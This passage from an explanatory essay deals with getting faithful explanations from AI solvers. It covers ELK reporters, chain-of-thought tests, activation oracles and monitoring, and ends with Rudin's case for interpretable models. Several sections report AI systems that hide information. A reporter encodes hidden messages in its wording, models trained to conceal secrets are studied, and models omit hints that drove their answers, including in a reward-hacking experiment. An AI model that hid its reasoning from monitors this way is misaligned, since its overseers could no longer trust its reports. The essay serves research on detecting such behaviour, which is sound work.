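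Unlike this reporter, an explainer trained on a verifier's approval gets no correct answers in training about what the solver did, even in easy cases. But it has the advantage that the scratchpad is usually in ordinary language, so reporting it may take less work than figuring out what will convince the verifier. The predictor's state might be much harder to translate.

### Replies to the problem, and why they remain disputed

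Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favor the translator, some of which give the reporter better training answers. For instance, a person could plan the tampering and then label the result, which would penalize a reporter that simulates an unsuspecting observer. But the reporter could instead simulate a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would still fail once the system found a trick that depended on facts no person understood.

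Other replies add a penalty that the simulator should find harder to avoid.

| What the penalty targets | Why it might favor the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating a very large predictor could be more complex than that |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training questions |
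| Use of the predictor's last results, such as the finished video | The translator can answer as soon as the predictor works out the theft | If a robber tampers with the camera first, what people will believe is clear before the theft is |
| Working with many predictors | A translator fits only one predictor | The simulator can recognize its own predictor and give nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator handles each case separately | A reporter can learn to look consistent |

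The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 further proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers helped another AI system with some task, on the assumption that true answers would be the most useful. However, the reporter could use its choice of words to pass hidden information to the other system. Restricting the wording would help, but the reporter might still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check.

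These counterexamples don't show that training will produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they rejected a proposal if they could think of one case where it would fail. They call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. People who expect ordinary training to produce honest reporters therefore disagree with the report about how likely a simulator is, but they may agree that one is possible.

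Unlike the judge in these examples, an explainer's developer can also run experiments on the solver and show the judge the solver's scratchpad along with the explanation.

### Withholding the final answer

A developer can delete the solver's answer from the explainer's input and check whether the explainer still reaches it.

This doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The system can always give the solver's answer and show the explanation only when the explainer reaches the same answer. Suppose the solver gets 570 of 1,000 problems right, and the explainer reaches the solver's answer on 900. Accuracy stays at 57%, but 100 answers have no explanation. Some of those missing explanations would be useful warnings, because an explainer may fail to reach the solver's answer when the scratchpad contains a mistake or skips a step.

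Nobody seems to have tested this on an explainer that works from a solver's scratchpad. The closest evidence is still Tang and colleagues' finding that solutions written with the answer in view made worse training data.

The test is also easy to weaken by accident. Solvers often state an answer and then check it several times, so deleting the last line may leave the answer elsewhere in the scratchpad. On a yes-or-no question, an explainer that guesses will agree with the solver about half the time. A capable explainer might also ignore the scratchpad and solve the problem itself, so a developer should measure how often it reaches the solver's answer from the problem alone. If it agrees with the solver 85% of the time without the scratchpad and 90% with it, the agreement is weak evidence that the explainer used the scratchpad.

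Even a perfect result would show only that the steps lead to the answer. The pairing proof for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers would pass, even though the solver guessed the answer from a pattern.

### Altering the scratchpad

A developer can test whether the explainer follows the scratchpad by changing a step and checking whether the explanation changes too. In the library problem, the developer could change the scratchpad to give 3 × 42 as 136 and the total as 178. An explainer that reports the scratchpad will repeat these numbers or mark them as wrong. If it writes 126 and 168 without comment, it has solved the problem itself, and its text doesn't report the solver's work, though it might satisfy a user who wants the right total.

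*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* describes similar tests of how models use their own chains of thought. One test replaced the reasoning with text of the same length about a different puzzle, such as a date calculation in place of a pattern of binary digits. The resulting score, called substantivity, has the same formula as the necessity score, except that $q$ is now the probability of the original answer with the irrelevant text. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is about 0.91, close to the maximum of 1, so the content of the reasoning mattered. In another test, GPT-4o-mini reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning. A large drop in the answer's probability would suggest that the original wording carried hidden information.

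Both tests would work on an explainer if the developer measured the probability of its explanation instead of the probability of the answer. Explanations vary from one run to the next, so the developer would also need to run the explainer several times on the unaltered scratchpad. Testing each step of a 50-step scratchpad takes at least 50 extra runs, which is practical for a sample of problems but takes a lot of compute if done for every answer.

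To find out whether the scratchpad gave the real cause of the solver's answer, the developer has to alter what the solver reads, because editing the scratchpad can't show this. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test that slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and kept the cases where the hint influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left it out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

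Planted hints could also test an explainer, as suggested earlier for Young's traces. If the scratchpad omits the hint too, training the explainer better on scratchpads won't help it report the hint.

### Rewarding agreement step by step

The developer could also give the scratchpad to a grader and reward the explainer for matching it. Suppose the scratchpad has $s$ steps that the answer rests on, the explanation has $e$ steps, and $m$ steps appear in both. Two simple measures are

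$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{e}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{s}.$$

Precision falls when the explainer invents steps, and recall falls when it omits steps the solver took. In the library problem, the explanation from round 8 kept two of the solver's three steps and dropped the addition. Its precision would be 1 but its recall would be 2/3, so this reward would penalize the omission that Kim and Lee's reward allowed.

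Because the grader sees both the scratchpad and the explanation, the explainer can no longer earn full reward just by writing something a reader would believe. The grader doesn't have to be weak, because it compares the two texts rather than standing in for the user. As long as the solver is fixed, rewarding the explainer for matching the scratchpad doesn't affect what the solver writes there.

Some evidence suggests that a language model could do the grading. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score chains of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning whether they contained all the reasoning a user would need. The scores fell when the researchers deleted paragraphs or an important step. But an omission that an explainer has learned to hide may be harder to spot than a deliberate deletion. Park and colleagues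 found that models were poor at noticing missing steps, and Du and colleagues found that models could rarely tell which steps of a correct solution had mattered. A grader with these weaknesses would choose the wrong steps to count in $s$.

The explainer can also reach perfect agreement by copying the whole scratchpad, which doesn't help a weak verifier. The developer therefore has to add a reward for legibility, but every step that makes the text easier to check and isn't in the scratchpad will lower precision. The pairing proof would score badly although it is a better argument than the solver's. So rewarding agreement makes sense for the loan or the blood thinner, where the user needs the solver's reasons, but it could make explanations of mathematics worse. Nobody seems to have trained an explainer this way, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

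### Reading the solver's activations

None of these rewards checks the explanation against anything beyond the scratchpad unless the developer experiments on the solver. An explainer could instead read the solver's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes each word. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.

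Their oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers record activations from that model, then insert them into the oracle's own computation at placeholder words in its prompt. If $h$ is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the recorded one, the oracle continues from

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The rest of the prompt is a question, such as whether the text was positive. In some of the roughly one million training examples, the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions or classified a text. In others, it predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one.

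Three of the four main tests used models that other researchers had trained to hide something. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that looked inside the model. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. For the fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad advice, for example about money, and the oracles had to help identify what had changed. On three of the four tests, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only questioned the model.

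These are good results for a general tool, but explanations that gave the real reason a fifth of the time wouldn't be much use to a loan applicant. Karvonen and colleagues say the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words. An oracle might therefore not mention the postcode even if it affected the decision.

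An oracle may also recover the solver's input from the activations and then infer a likely answer, much as the human simulator does. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on made-up facts about fictional people and gave them prompts containing only a person's name. The oracles then had to state a fact about that person, such as their favorite food. For the open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. The input didn't contain these facts, so the oracles were getting some information about them from the activations, though not much.

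Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their training answers from experiments. They kept a target model fixed, as in the decoupled game, and trained separate explainers on three kinds of question: what a pattern in the activations responds to, how replacing an activation changes the output, and how removing part of the input changes it. For the last kind, they ran the target with and without a hint and recorded whether its answer changed. The label therefore records a cause of the answer and doesn't depend on what a person would believe. This removes the tie between the translator and the simulator, at least for questions that an experiment can settle.

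They also compared explainers on the question about activation patterns. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Agreement with reference descriptions | Score on complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion trained from random values | 63.9 | 12.6 |
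| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion pre-trained to match activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No explainer, description of the most similar known pattern | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target and its close relative did best, and a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, did worse. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can learn to explain its own internals better than other models can. But the larger model needs a conversion to read the target's activations. It improved a great deal when the researchers first trained that conversion to match the two models' activations, instead of initializing it randomly and training it along with the explainer. That fits the objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model has an advantage only because it already works with the same kind of activations, not because it introspects.

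Other results count against privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how each of them would behave. When trained on data about the other model, each predicted that model's behavior as well as the model itself did. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a system can solve standard tests of this kind without access to the target model's internals.

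This suggests that a separate explainer can learn what influences a solver. Kim and Lee's explainer also started from the same model as their solver, so it could probably read the solver's activations without converting them. However, an explainer trained on a solver's behavior may learn only what the solver usually does. It would then describe ordinary cases well but miss those in which the solver did something different.

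The developer also needs access to the solver's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. A new solver may need a new explainer, though Karvonen and colleagues' oracles worked on altered versions of the models they were trained on.

### Keeping the solver's reasoning beside the explanation

The simplest safeguard is to keep the original scratchpad and let a monitor, which could be a person or another model, read it along with the explanation. The monitor doesn't need the explanation to be faithful, because it can look for the kidney note in the scratchpad. As the argument for inspectability requires, the developer must never reward the solver for how the scratchpad looks.

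By one measure, current scratchpads are readable enough. Emmons and colleagues used a model to score the chains of thought of five models on hard problems that those models had solved. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, but the participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found its traces confusing and tiring. The studies used different problems, but the difference in judges probably matters more. A strong model can follow long, repetitive text that would tire a person, so the monitor may have to be a model too.

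A readable scratchpad could still be deceptive if the solver could choose what to put in it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models in 2026 on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Success rates for following the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

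Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised control slightly. Longer reasoning reduced it, as did further reinforcement learning, which cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten. These reductions are encouraging because they suggest that a solver trained hard for correctness would struggle to disguise its reasoning.

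But avoiding a word on request differs from hiding a plan, and OpenAI says its tasks could overestimate or underestimate the control that matters. It also says low control doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work, since training that directly targets the reasoning could make the reasoning less informative. Control rose with model size, so the results may not hold for later models. OpenAI planned to report the measure for its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

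The hint experiments showed that a solver can also leave something out without being skilled at controlling its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers tried to get Claude to disclose more hints by training it on harder problems, where it would need its chain of thought more. The share of hints it disclosed rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one test and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

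Anthropic notes that these questions were easy enough to answer without writing out any reasoning. On hard problems, a model may have to write out its real reasoning. If so, the scratchpad is most informative for long proofs and plans, and least informative for quick judgements such as whether to refuse a loan.

This safeguard needs some computation to run the monitor, and it requires the developer to store reasoning that may contain private information or trade secrets. It also complements the other safeguards. A monitor that has the scratchpad can catch an explainer's omissions, and experiments with planted hints can show how much is missing from the scratchpad itself.

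### The case against separating them

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on explanations of this kind. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she defines a black box as a model that people can't understand, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. She argues that an explanation of such a model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. If it is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

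She also argues that people often exaggerate how much accuracy they would lose with an interpretable model. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can read the rules, which are the actual basis of the prediction.

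Rudin's argument about wrong explanations applies best to explanations that substitute for the whole model. A proof of one theorem can be entirely correct without imitating the solver on other problems. A report that a different postcode would have changed one decision can also be true without being complete. But the objection does apply when a user wants to know how a solver decides in general, because an explainer short enough to read will leave out cases, and some of them may matter.

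Her claim about accuracy is harder to apply to language models. Most of her examples use structured data, such as tables with a few meaningful columns like age or income, and nobody has a short list of rules that solves competition mathematics. She does discuss image recognition, including a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of known birds and is about as accurate as less interpretable networks. So the reply doesn't refute her argument, but someone has to show a comparable model for language before developers can rely on one.

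Accepting the legibility tax of the 2024 game would not give a user what Rudin wants either. That prover's text was easy to check, but the prover was still a huge neural network, and its text might not have described the computation behind its answer. The user would avoid errors introduced by a separate explainer, but the prover's own text could still be a rationalization, whereas a rule list avoids both problems.

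Whether to accept lower accuracy depends on how much harm a false reason does. Let $t$ be the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, and $q$ the share of cases in which the explainer would give a false reason. Let $V$ be the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and $H$ the harm from a false reason. If the interpretable model always gives its true reasons, it is the better choice when

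$$qH > tV.$$

Suppose the explainer gives a false reason in 10% of cases. An interpretable model that is 3 percentage points less accurate is still better if a false reason does more than 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the model is 20 points less accurate, about the loss in OpenAI's experiment, a false reason would have to do more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. A lender with a table of incomes and repayment records will probably lose little accuracy by using readable rules, and it owes applicants the real reason for a refusal. A mathematician who has a machine-checked proof loses nothing if the accompanying story of its discovery is false, so even a small loss of accuracy would not be worthwhile.
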